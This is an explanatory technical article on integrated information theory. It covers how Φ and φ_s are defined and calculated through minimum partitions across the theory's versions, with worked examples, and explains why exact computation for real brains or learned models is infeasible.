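# Integrated information theory's Φ, the minimum partition, and prediction-loss proxies in learned models

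## What does integrated information theory claim, and what is Φ meant to measure?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published in 2004 and has revised with colleagues several times since. Consciousness here means experience of any kind, which a person loses in dreamless sleep and regains on waking. According to IIT, a physical system has experience to the extent that its parts act on one another as a single whole, so that dividing the system would destroy some of its causal power over itself. The Greek capital letter Φ (phi) usually denotes the amount of integrated information, which the theory equates with the amount of consciousness.

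Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, uses two examples to argue that consciousness requires both a large number of possible states and parts that affect one another. A photodiode, which reacts to light, can tell a bright screen from a dark one, and so can a person. But the photodiode has only two possible states, while the person could have entered a different state for every frame of every film ever made, and seeing plain light rules all of those out. A one-megapixel camera contains a million photodiodes and can enter 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different states, yet hardly anyone believes that it sees. Tononi argues that the camera lacks consciousness because its photodiodes never affect one another. Cutting the sensor chip into a million pieces would not change how the camera performs, whereas disconnecting the parts of a brain is disastrous.

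The camera example shows that having many possible states is not enough for consciousness, but a camera lacks many things that brains have, so the example doesn't show that integration is the missing ingredient. Tononi and his colleagues base their case for integration on the character of experience itself.

### From experience to physical requirements

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it, whereas most neuroscientists who study consciousness start from brain activity and ask which kinds accompany experience. The fourth version of the theory, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), takes the existence of experience as given and lists five properties, called axioms, that every conceivable experience is supposed to have. An experience exists for the one who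 has it (intrinsicality), is this particular one (information), is a single whole (integration), has definite borders (exclusion), and has a structure of related contents (composition). Each axiom has a corresponding postulate, a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious. In these postulates, to exist physically means only to be able to affect something and be affected by something, an ability called cause–effect power.

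Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axiom to postulate as an inference to a good explanation. Because the step is not a deduction, someone can accept all the axioms and still doubt the physical claims that Tononi and his colleagues attach to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of epiphenomenalists, who agree that experience exists but hold that it causes nothing. They can accept the axiom of existence and reject the requirement of causal power.

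Φ takes its name from integration. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, illustrated this property with the word "SONO" in the middle of a page. Seeing it is different from having one experience of "SO" and another of "NO". The argument is that anyone who tries to imagine an experience without this unity ends up imagining two experiences, each of them unified. The matching physical requirement is that the system cannot be divided into parts that would do just as well alone. To test this, one divides the system into parts, replaces some or all of the influence between them with random noise, and measures how much less the system constrains its own past and future states. Such a division is called a partition. The minimum partition is the one that does the least damage, after a correction for the number and size of the parts, and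 the damage it does is the system's integrated information. If some partition does no damage, the system does not count as a single system. A partition can cut influence in just one direction, so a part that sends signals to the rest but receives none does not belong to the system. A network in which signals run only forward, from input to output, therefore has zero integrated information as a whole.

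If a brain is integrated, then the brain minus one neuron probably is too, and so are countless other overlapping sets of units. The exclusion postulate therefore counts only the overlapping set with the most integrated information as conscious. In a toy system of three units, A, B and C, Albantakis and colleagues calculate a value of 0.17 for the pair AB, 0.13 for the full trio and 0.04 for A alone. The pair is therefore the conscious system (a "complex", in the theory's vocabulary), and the trio is not, even though it is integrated. The same rule determines whether the relevant units are neurons or groups of neurons, and whether the relevant time steps last milliseconds or seconds.

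Under the exclusion axiom, whether a set of units is conscious depends partly on what surrounds it, because a larger set with a higher score would displace it. No score for one set, however high, can therefore establish on its own that the set is conscious. In *Integrated information theory*, a sympathetic but critical review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) consider exclusion a reasonable assumption but one that, unlike the other axioms, is not obvious from introspection.

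### Units, states and bits

The measure uses a little probability theory, which can be explained with coins. A unit is one element of the system under study, such as a neuron or a logic gate. The system's state is what all its units are doing at one moment. In IIT 4.0 each unit has two states, so a coin can represent a unit, with heads and tails as its states.

A transition probability matrix gives the probability of each next state from each current state. For example, if a machine turns a coin over with probability 0.1 each second and otherwise leaves it alone, the coin's matrix has two rows. From heads, the next face is heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1; from tails, these probabilities are swapped. Two such coins, each with its own machine, have four joint states. Two tails stay two tails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and only the first coin turns with probability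 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two-unit example in the *Glossary of IIT Terms* (2024) by Grasso, Juel and colleagues has these same two entries. Each additional two-state unit doubles the number of rows and columns.

To fill in the table, the experimenter has to set the system to each of its states in turn and record what follows. Just watching the coins is not enough in principle, because some states may never come up. The theory then gives every starting state equal weight, however rare it is in practice.

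Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and two fair tosses have 2. A toss of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing when you know another. Before you look at the sticky coin, its next face is as uncertain as a fair toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. Once you see the present face, the conditional entropy of the next is 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing the present face reduces your uncertainty about the next.

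Log loss measures the quality of a forecaster's probabilities. It is the average, over many events, of minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who always answers "fifty-fifty" about the sticky coin has a log loss of 1 bit. Someone who gives 0.9 to the face now showing gets 0.47 bits, which is the conditional entropy, and no forecaster who sees only that face can do better in the long run. Overconfidence increases the loss, so a forecaster who says 0.99 instead of 0.9 gets about 0.68 bits.

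Two coins can illustrate integration if each copies the face that the other showed a second ago. Anyone who can see both coins knows their next state exactly, so the conditional entropy is zero. Anyone who can see only the first coin has a full bit of uncertainty about its next face, and the same holds for the second coin. Treating the pair as two separate things therefore loses 2 bits of predictability. The sticky coins on their separate machines lose none when treated separately, and neither do the pixels of Tononi's camera.

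A learned predictive model is a neural network trained to predict its next input or its own next state, usually by gradually lowering its log loss on many examples. Examples include language models, which predict the next piece of a text, world models, which predict what an environment will do next, and many recurrent networks, which carry their internal activity forward from one step to the next. The model's latent state is the list of internal activations from which it makes its predictions. A network that reads the sticky coin's record one face at a time must encode at least the latest face in its latent state to reach a log loss of 0.47 bits. Each activation can count as a unit, but activations vary continuously, and Grasso and colleagues allow units only two states. Someone therefore has to choose how to convert the activations into two-state units before IIT's own formulas apply.

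People want to measure integration in learned models because behaviour and verbal report, the usual evidence for experience, are weak evidence when a network has been trained to reproduce human text. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues asked whether machines that recognise faces or answer hard questions were approaching human consciousness. Under IIT, the answer depends on how a machine's internal parts affect one another, not on its output.

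### Four versions and a change of symbols

The core idea has stayed put since 2004. The mathematics has not, and neither has the notation, which causes real confusion.

In what later became IIT 1.0, Tononi defined Φ as the information that can pass in both directions across a system's weakest division into two. This gave a single value for the system's capacity, whatever its current state. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, made the measure depend on the current state. In one of their examples, a ring of three AND gates, each gate switches on only if both of the others were on. The state with just the third gate on can have come from only one of the eight possible earlier states, so entering it yields 3 bits of information about the past. The state with all gates off can have come from four, so it yields 1 bit. Balduzzi and Tononi wrote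 the integrated information of the whole system as a lower-case φ.

In IIT 3.0, Oizumi and colleagues used lower-case φ for individual mechanisms (such as a single gate or a group of gates within the system) and went back to using capital Φ for the system as a whole. Their Φ measures how much the minimum partition changes the full set of causes and effects that the system's mechanisms specify.

In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues use two separate quantities. System integrated information, φ_s, is the loss at the system's minimum partition, and it determines which set of units is conscious. Φ is then computed only for that set. This requires going through every subset of its units, finding the causes and effects that the subset specifies irreducibly (a "distinction"), finding the overlaps between distinctions ("relations"), and adding up the integrated information of all the distinctions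 and relations. The resulting structure is supposed to account for what the experience is like, and the sum, Φ, for how much of it there is.

| Version | Loss at the whole system's minimum partition | Decides which system is conscious | Amount of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2004) | Φ | Φ | Φ |
| 2.0 (2008) | φ | φ | φ |
| 3.0 (2014) | Φ | Φ | Φ |
| 4.0 (2023) | φ_s | φ_s | Φ, a sum over distinctions and relations |

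Φ in IIT 4.0 is a different quantity from Φ in earlier versions. Cutting a system once, at its weakest point, and measuring the loss is an attempt to measure what 4.0 calls φ_s. The result gives little information about 4.0's Φ, which depends on the internal details of the structure.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) have since amended the theory. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, they argued that a system can make a difference by selecting a state only if it has alternatives to that state. They capped φ_s accordingly, so a fully deterministic system, which has no alternatives, scores zero. The two copying coins have positive integrated information under the 2023 formulas but none under the new ones. Many trained networks compute each step deterministically from the last, so the amendment could matter a good deal for them. However, Mayner and colleagues also count fluctuations in a system's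 surroundings as a possible source of indeterminism when the system is described at a coarser scale.

Not all researchers use the newest version of the theory. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses the amended φ_s, *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* uses version 3.0, and *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) covers the Φ of 3.0, the Φ of 4.0 and φ_s. There are also simplified stand-ins for the official versions, and many of these are called Φ too. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six candidate measures on the same small simulated networks, and no two agreed across all the analyses. A reported value of Φ therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

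## How is integrated information calculated from the minimum partition?

The 2008 calculation is the easiest to start with because it involves only the past and uses an ordinary measure of information.

### The 2008 definition

Balduzzi and Tononi apply Bayes' rule to the transition probability matrix to calculate the probability of each possible earlier state, given the system's present state. Suppose that two units copy each other without error, like the copying coins, and that both are now on. Both must have been on before, so the present state narrows four possible earlier states to one, which yields 2 bits of information.

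The next step is to repeat the calculation for each part on its own, treating everything outside that part as random noise. Neither unit's present state gives any information about its own past, so splitting the pair loses the full 2 bits.

For a division of a system X into parts A and B, the loss is

loss = D[ p(past of X | present of X) ‖ p(past of A | present of A) × p(past of B | present of B) ]

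Here D is the relative entropy, the extra log loss of a forecaster who uses the distribution on the right when the one on the left is correct. It is zero when the two distributions match, as they do when four units form two separate copying pairs. The four units together yield 4 bits about their past, but each pair yields 2 bits by itself, so a cut between the pairs loses no information and the set of four has no integrated information.

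The loss shrinks when copying is less reliable. If each unit copies the other correctly nine times in ten, the four possible pasts have probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, while the parts taken separately still give each past a probability of 0.25. The loss is then 1.06 bits, which is also the extra log loss of an ideal forecaster who can predict each unit only from that unit's own past.

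The 2008 measure applies only to systems that have discrete states and whose next state depends only on the present one. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* gives these two restrictions as the reason for developing other measures.

### Why the raw loss is not enough

A pair of units can be split in only one way, but larger systems have many possible cuts, and the raw losses from those cuts are not comparable. Mediano and colleagues point out that the information two parts share cannot exceed the entropy of the smaller part. Cutting off a single two-state unit can therefore destroy at most about 1 bit in each direction, however strongly that unit is connected to the rest.

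A system might have eight units in two groups of four, with dense wiring within each group and little between them. If separating the groups loses 3 bits and cutting off any single unit loses 2 bits, the most that cut could lose, then minimizing raw loss means cutting off a single unit. This misses the weak connection between the groups and selects a unit that is as firmly attached as it can be.

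Normalisation corrects for this. Dividing each loss by the maximum entropy of the smaller part gives 2/1 = 2 for the single unit and 3/4 = 0.75 for the split between the groups, so the minimum partition is the split between the groups. Normalisation is used only to select the partition, so the integrated information is the raw loss there, 3 bits, not 0.75. Mediano and colleagues describe the same rule for all the measures they compare.

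### Finding the cause and effect states in IIT 4.0

IIT 4.0 keeps the two-stage rule but defines loss differently. It measures loss over both the past and the future, using one selected state from each instead of comparing whole distributions.

If the two copying units, A and B, are both on and each copies the other's last state with reliability 0.9, both will be on at the next step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each of the two states with just one unit on has probability 0.09, and the state with both off has probability 0.01.

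The calculation begins by finding the effect state, the next state that the present one favours most. For each candidate, Albantakis and colleagues compute

intrinsic information = p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the candidate's probability given the present state, and q is its average probability when an experimenter starts the system equally often in every state. They call the logarithm the informativeness, because it measures how far the present state raises the candidate's probability above chance. The factor p in front is the selectivity. For "both on", q is 0.25, so the informativeness is log₂(0.81/0.25) = 1.70 and the product is 1.37. The other three candidates are less likely than chance and get negative values, so "both on" is the effect state. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit, which is a number of bits weighted by a probability.

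Selectivity makes intrinsic information behave differently from mutual information. A unit whose next state is fully determined, but would otherwise be equally likely to be either of two states, has 1 ibit. Adding a second unit that behaves at random leaves the mutual information between present and future at 1 bit but lowers the intrinsic information to 0.5 ibits, because no joint state now has a probability above one half. Albantakis and colleagues defend this by arguing that every experience is a specific one, so a system must select one state, which it does not do if its causal power is spread thinly over many.

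Finding the cause state takes an extra step because its selectivity is a backward probability, the chance that a given past state preceded the present one. Bayes' rule gives this probability, assuming every past state is equally likely at the start. Informativeness is still a forward quantity, measuring how much the past state raises the probability of the present state. For the copying pair, the four past states lead to "both on" with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 1, so the backward probabilities are the same numbers. The cause state is also "both on", again with 1.37 ibits.

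Cause and effect values do not always match. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, built a network of four deterministic units, each with its own rule, that has 4 ibits of both intrinsic cause information and intrinsic effect information. When they made one unit unreliable, so that it reached its expected state with probability 0.6, both values fell to 1.95 ibits. When they instead gave one unit the same rule as another, two different past states could lead to the present one, and the cause value fell to 1.5 ibits while the effect value fell only to 3.

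### Making directional cuts

A partition in IIT 4.0 divides the units into two or more parts and cuts each part's inputs, outputs, or both. Cutting a connection means recalculating the receiving unit's probabilities as if a fair coin toss had set the sender's state, while leaving the receiving unit's other inputs unchanged.

One-way cuts reveal weaknesses in a system's integration that a two-way cut would miss. In Marshall and colleagues' example, one part receives signals from the rest of the system but sends none back. Cutting the connections in both directions affects the system because the part loses its inputs, but cutting only the part's outputs changes nothing because it has none, so φ_s is zero.

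The loss at a cut has the same form as the intrinsic information, with the probability after the cut in place of the chance probability:

φ_e = p × log₂(p / p after the cut)

This calculation is for the effect side and uses only the effect state already found. On the cause side, the backward probability of the cause state multiplies a logarithm that compares how likely that cause was to produce the present state with and without the cut. The integrated information for that cut is the smaller of the cause and effect values. IIT 4.0 justifies taking the smaller value by Albantakis and colleagues' principle of minimal existence, that nothing exists more than the least it exists. A system that strongly constrains its future but hardly depends on its own past therefore gets the low value.

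The loss at each cut is then normalised by dividing it by the number of connections the cut could sever, counting every possible connection whether or not it exists. Marshall and colleagues proved that the loss can never exceed this number, so the result is the loss as a share of the largest possible one. Replacing one input with a coin toss can at worst halve the probability that the receiving unit reaches its specified state, a loss of 1 bit. Replacing m inputs can at worst divide that probability by 2 to the power of m, a loss of m bits, and the losses of separate units add up. In the eight-unit system above, separating the two groups in both directions could sever 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 connections, whereas isolating one unit could sever only 14.

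Three of Marshall and colleagues' four-unit networks show how integrated information depends on the wiring. In a symmetric network with no weakly linked parts, integrated information was 48.1% of intrinsic information. The figure was 21.2% for two strongly linked pairs with weak links between them, where the minimum partition ran between the pairs. It was 10.0% for three strongly linked units with a weakly linked fourth, where the minimum partition cut only the fourth unit's influence on the others.

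The copying pair has three possible cuts. One stops A from influencing B, so B turns on with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the probability of "both on" drops from 0.81 to 0.45. The loss is 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.45) = 0.69 ibits.

| Connections cut | Probability of "both on" after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Severable connections | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
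| B to A | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.37 | 2 | 0.69 |

The cause side gives the same losses, because its leading factor, the backward probability, is also 0.81 and the probability of reaching the present state falls in the same way. All three cuts have the same loss per connection. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the partition with the largest unnormalised loss, so the minimum partition cuts both connections. Under the 2023 formulas, the pair has a φ_s of 1.37 ibits.

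That number depends on an exact tie. If B copies A with reliability 0.899 instead of 0.9, cutting that slightly weaker connection alone has the lowest loss per connection, and φ_s drops to 0.68 ibits, half its former value.

Such jumps are common. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) scanned 400 random networks and found 849 places where φ_s changes abruptly. In 99% of these jumps, φ_s changed by between 25% and 100%. In one network of four units, φ_s was 1.13 bits at a tie and 0.33 bits after an arbitrarily small change in one unit's reliability. He and colleagues attribute the jumps to the two-stage rule, which selects a cut by its loss per connection but reports its raw loss. When two cuts sever different numbers of connections, a small change in the network can switch which one is selected, and φ_s then jumps from one raw loss to the other. In the same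 four-unit network, the full cause–effect structure changed by only 0.02%, and the set of units that counted as conscious stayed the same. A difference in φ_s between two similar networks may therefore reflect a switch of partition more than a difference in how they work.

### The cap on φ_s

Under the 2023 formulas, more reliable copying always means more integration, up to 2 ibits for a pair that copies perfectly. The cap that Mayner and colleagues proposed in an October 2025 preprint, and published in *Entropy* in April 2026, changes this. They illustrate the need for alternatives with a single unit that copies its own state without error. An experimenter can set the unit to on or off and see that its state affects what follows, but a unit that is on and left alone has always been on and will always stay on.

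They measure the availability of alternatives with a quantity called intrinsic differentiation,

differentiation = −log₂ p

where p is the probability of the effect state given the present state (or, on the cause side, the backward probability of the cause state). It is zero when the state is certain. The product of selectivity and informativeness, which the 2023 paper called intrinsic information, becomes "intrinsic specification", and intrinsic information now means the smaller of differentiation and specification, taken over both cause and effect. The new system integrated information is

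φ_s = min(φ_c, φ_e, intrinsic information)

where φ_c and φ_e are the losses at the minimum partition. For the copying pair, the differentiation is −log₂ 0.81 = 0.30 ibits on both sides. This is well below the loss of 1.37, so the cap sets the result and φ_s is 0.30 ibits.

*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* gives an exact formula for the copying pair at any reliability r between 0.5 and 1:

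φ_s = min{ 2r² log₂(2r), −2 log₂ r }

The first term is the loss from cutting both connections, and the second is the cap. The formula matched the output of PyPhi, the standard software for these calculations, at all 101 reliabilities tested in the paper. The formula gives these values in ibits.

| Reliability | Loss at the minimum partition (φ_s in 2023) | Differentiation (the cap) | φ_s with the cap |
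|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.772 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The amended φ_s peaks at a reliability of about 0.772. Below the peak the cap has no effect, so at 0.75 a slight difference between the two reliabilities would still break the tie and cut φ_s from 0.66 to 0.33. At 0.9 the cap lies below both possible losses, so φ_s is the same whichever cut is chosen.

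Differentiation resembles entropy, but it measures the surprise of only the one next state that the system specifies, while entropy averages the surprise over every possible next state. For the pair at reliability 0.9, differentiation is therefore 0.30 and entropy is 0.94 bits. Mayner and colleagues also do not equate differentiation with random behaviour in the smallest components. Many detailed states of a group of neurons can correspond to one state of the group as a whole, so the group can have alternatives even if the neurons are nearly deterministic.

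One could object that the amended measure treats hypothetical states inconsistently. Specification still depends on what the system would do if an experimenter put it in states other than its current one, which is how the chance probability q is obtained. But differentiation depends only on what can follow or precede the current state. If hypothetical states can give the perfectly copying unit its specification, it's not obvious why they can't also count as its alternatives. Mayner and colleagues base their answer on the intrinsicality postulate, which requires that a system's power be power for the system itself, so the cap will mainly persuade people who already accept that postulate and their reading of it.

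The change also affects systems that are neither very small nor perfectly reliable. Mayner and colleagues recalculated a six-unit network from the 2023 paper whose units become more deterministic as a parameter K rises. The cap starts to lower φ_s at a K of about 2.84, which is below the value of 4 used in the 2023 paper. At a K of 4, the six units still form a single conscious system, but with a lower φ_s.

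In another of their examples, two noisy AND gates can count either as two units or as one larger unit that is on only when both gates are on. An earlier analysis gave the larger unit the higher φ_s at an error rate of 0.05. With the cap, the two separate gates have the higher φ_s at any error rate below 0.096. Because IIT assigns consciousness to whichever description has the most integrated information, the cap changes which units make up the conscious system.

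### Comparing overlapping systems

If the two units are rewired so that each copies only its own last state, again with reliability 0.9, each possible next state from "both on" has the same probability as before. The cause state, the effect state, the specification of 1.37 ibits and the differentiation of 0.30 are also unchanged. But the units no longer influence each other, so every partition leaves the probability of "both on" at 0.81. The logarithm of 0.81/0.81 is zero, so φ_s is zero. This holds at every reliability, with or without the cap. It is therefore impossible to tell which network is integrated by observing only what each does from "both on". Finding out requires starting the networks with one unit on and the other off.

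IIT 4.0 requires the same calculation for every candidate set of units, including single ones, so a smaller set can be integrated even when the pair scores zero. A single unit has no parts to separate, so Mayner and colleagues set its φ_s equal to its intrinsic information. For a self-copying unit with reliability 0.9, this is the smaller of 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 = 0.76 and −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15. Under IIT, the self-copying network therefore consists of two conscious systems with 0.15 ibits each. In the mutual-copying network, neither unit influences its own next state, so each scores zero alone and the pair is the conscious system.

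Units left out of a candidate system become background conditions. To calculate effects, Albantakis and colleagues hold the background in its present state. To calculate causes, they need its past state, which the present does not always determine, so they average over the possible past states, weighting each by its probability given the present.

After scoring every candidate, one keeps the set with the highest φ_s, discards every set that overlaps it, and repeats the search among the rest. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest score, Marshall and colleagues discard both, reasoning that neither has a definite border.

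Marshall and colleagues demonstrate the search on eight units, A to H. A to E form a cluster with a loop of strong connections, F mostly influences itself, and G and H mostly influence each other. The search finds three complexes: F alone with 0.49 ibits, the five-unit cluster with 0.12, and the noisy pair GH with 0.06. They then built the cluster one unit at a time. Intrinsic information rose with every unit, but φ_s stayed low from A up to ABCD because a cut could always separate the newest unit without breaking a strong connection. φ_s rose substantially only when E closed the loop. Adding F, G or H to the finished cluster lowered φ_s again because a cut could separate the added unit by breaking only weak connections.

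### From the conscious system to Φ

The calculation up to this point yields φ_s and a set of units. Φ comes from a second calculation inside that set.

For every subset of the units, one looks for the cause and the effect that the subset specifies most irreducibly, each of which can concern any group of units in the system. The method is much the same as before. One finds the favoured state, cuts the subset's links to it in the least damaging way, and measures the loss. The smaller of the cause and effect losses is the subset's integrated information, φ_d. A subset with a φ_d above zero contributes a distinction if its cause and effect agree with the states that the whole system specifies.

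In the copying pair, unit A has "B on" as both its cause and its effect. Cutting A off from B lowers the probability of "B on" from 0.9 to 0.5, so φ_d is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.76 ibits. Unit B contributes a matching distinction about A. The subset containing both units contributes nothing, because its influence splits without loss into A's influence on B and B's influence on A.

Distinctions are related if their causes or effects include the same units in the same states. To calculate a relation's integrated information, one divides each distinction's φ_d by the number of different units in its cause and effect, multiplies the result by the number of units in the overlap, and takes the lowest figure. A distinction can also be related to itself if its cause and effect overlap. Both distinctions in the copying pair are related to themselves, since A's cause and effect both concern B, and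 B's both concern A. Each of these relations has 0.76 ibits of integrated information. There are no other relations, because the two distinctions share no units with each other.

Under the 2023 formulas, the pair's two distinctions and two relations add up to a Φ of 4 × 0.76, or about 3.05 ibits, compared with a φ_s of 1.37.

In larger systems, φ_s and Φ can differ greatly because the number of possible relations grows quickly with system size. Albantakis and colleagues compared several six-unit networks in the same state. A one-way ring had a φ_s of 1.74 ibits but only single-unit distinctions and few relations. A lattice with specialised connections had 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations, and a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

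## Why can Φ not be computed for real systems?

The lattice with a Φ of 11,452 ibits has only six units, while a roundworm has about 300 neurons and a person has tens of billions. Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain, partly because it would take too much computation. Another reason is that IIT's formulas may have no single answer for a brain, in which case unlimited computing power would not help.

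### Counting the work

A system of n two-state units has 2ⁿ joint states, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. IIT assumes that, given the present state, each unit's next state is independent of the others'. The PyPhi software can therefore store one probability per unit for each present state, so ten units need 10,240 numbers instead of about a million. But the number of present states still doubles with every added unit. Setting a 64-unit system to each of its states once would take 585 years at a billion states per second, and noisy units require many trials per state.

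Leaving some units out does not solve the problem, because recordings of the remaining units may not determine φ_s. He et al. showed that when one unit of a four-unit network goes unrecorded, networks whose φ_s differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings. Any valid 95% confidence interval for φ_s must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however much data is collected. The largest value a four-unit system can have under the amended formulas is 1.21 bits, so the interval covers most of the possible range on average.

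The number of cuts grows even faster than the number of states. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n units into two parts, which is 511 for ten units and about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ for 64. IIT 4.0 also allows three or more parts and cuts each part's inputs, outputs or both. A connection from one part to another survives only if the first part's outputs and the second part's inputs are intact, so many of these combinations sever the same connections. A division into k parts allows 3ᵏ − 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 2 different cuts. The total over all divisions is 3 for the copying pair, 150 for four units (the number He and colleagues report) and about 40 million for ten units.

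| | 2 units | 4 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint states | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Candidate sets of units | 3 | 15 | 1,023 |
| Divisions into two parts | 1 | 7 | 511 |
| Divisions into any number of parts (including one) | 2 | 15 | 115,975 |
| Different directed cuts in IIT 4.0 | 3 | 150 | 40,124,922 |

The last three rows cover only one candidate set, the full set of units. To find the conscious system, one has to repeat the search for every smaller set.

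Papers describe this growth differently. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) calls the number of cuts super-exponential. That is true of divisions into any number of parts, but the paper's definition uses two parts, and the number of two-part divisions only roughly doubles with each added unit. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, puts the IIT 4.0 search at order n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n), without giving a proof. At ten units, the number of directed cuts is still eleven times larger than n!, but n! eventually overtakes it.

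### What exact software can handle

PyPhi originally implemented IIT 3.0, in which testing a single cut requires recomputing the system's whole cause–effect structure without the severed connections. A ten-unit system has 1,022 possible one-way cuts into two parts. For each cut, the program may have to check 1,023 groups of units as mechanisms, and each mechanism against 1,023 groups that it might affect. That makes more than a billion combinations for one candidate set, and each combination has its own partitions to test.

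The 2017 paper that introduced the PyPhi software gives running times for rings of noisy majority gates, each of which tends to switch on when most of its inputs are on. Finding the conscious system took about 1 second for three gates, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven, on 32 processor cores. The paper gives the running time as O(n53ⁿ), so it grows at most in proportion to n × 53ⁿ. The timings are compatible with this bound, since the measured time grew about 620-fold between five and seven gates and n × 53ⁿ grows about 3,900-fold. Reading the formula as a misprint for n⁵ × 3ⁿ fits the timings less well, because n⁵ × 3ⁿ grows only 48-fold over the same range.

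*PyPhi* gives a practical limit of roughly 10 to 12 units. For the majority gates, computation time rose about 25-fold with each added unit between five and seven. At that rate ten gates would take nearly five years, so the stated limit presumably applies to networks whose wiring makes Φ easier to compute. Missing connections help a great deal. For instance, if any unit has no path to some other unit, Φ is zero and the program can skip the search.

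The software also has two optional shortcuts. One tests only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, which for seven units means 14 cuts instead of 126. This reduced the running time from 2.75 hours to 0.63. In IIT 3.0, the shortcut gives an upper bound on Φ, because Φ is the smallest loss over all cuts and skipping some can raise the result but never lower it. In IIT 4.0, the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because the raw loss at the true minimum partition may be higher or lower than at the cut the shortcut selects. The other shortcut ignores mechanisms that become irreducible only after a cut. According to *PyPhi*, it is often accurate, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

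In IIT 4.0, finding φ_s no longer requires a new cause–effect structure for each cut, but there are far more cuts to test. Computing Φ then requires finding the relations among the distinctions in the set of units with the highest φ_s, and any group of those distinctions might form a relation. The 27 distinctions in the six-unit lattice could combine in 134 million ways. Ten units can have up to 1,023 distinctions, which could combine in about 10³⁰⁸ ways, too many for any program to list.

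All these figures describe particular procedures, so they don't rule out a faster one. Nobody seems to have published a proof that computing Φ or φ_s is hard in the technical sense used in computer science. However, the chance probability q in IIT 4.0 is an average over every starting state, so for an arbitrary transition table an exact method has to read the whole table, which doubles in size with each added unit. Networks in which each unit has only a few inputs can avoid reading a full table because a short list of rules describes them completely.

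### Proofs for regular networks

In a very regular network, a mathematical proof can take the place of the search. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studied a ring in which each unit looks at itself and its two clockwise neighbours and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. For every ring of eight or more units whose size is not a multiple of three, Mayeux proved that the whole ring has a higher φ_s than any smaller set within it. When all the units are on, Φ is at least

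2^⌊n²/8⌋ × 2⁻ⁿ / (2n) − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The bound is useless up to 11 units, since it is negative there, but it reaches about 27 million at 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ at 40. Mayeux checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

The result depends on the 2023 formulas. Under the amendment by Mayner and colleagues, the ring has a φ_s of zero and is not a conscious system, because every unit in it is deterministic. Mayeux's work also shows that extrapolating from small cases is risky. He had expected Φ to grow much faster in these rings, and built a substantial part of the formal development on that expectation before finding it was false. Networks whose Φ grows at very different rates can look nearly the same at the sizes PyPhi can handle.

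General bounds exist too, but they are loose. In *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023), Zaeemzadeh and Tononi showed that φ_s cannot exceed the largest number of connections that a cut can sever, n(n − 1). For four units this bound is 12, about ten times the maximum of 1.21 that He and colleagues give under the amended formulas. The known upper bound on Φ is too loose to help estimate the Φ of a particular network. It grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which at 20 units has more than 315,000 digits.

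Symmetry can also settle which cut to use, though a brain or a trained network has no such symmetry. For noisy units that copy one another around a ring, *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* combines a check of the cuts for two to eight units with a proof for every size. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) considered infinitely many units in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*. In their model, every unit in a region has the same connections, so the minimum partition isolates one unit, and each unit responds only to the average activity of the regions. However, they had to simplify the measure. Their version covers effects but not causes, follows them over many time steps, and lets units outside the mechanism behave normally, where IIT would replace them with noise.

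### Faster searches for the minimum partition

Researchers who work with brain recordings have mostly replaced Φ with simpler measures and then looked for a quick way to find the minimum partition. Some of these measures are submodular, a property similar to diminishing returns: adding a unit to a set raises the measure at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. If a submodular measure also stays the same when the two parts are swapped, an algorithm by Maurice Queyranne always finds the minimum over all two-part divisions. The number of evaluations it needs grows only as the cube of the number of units.

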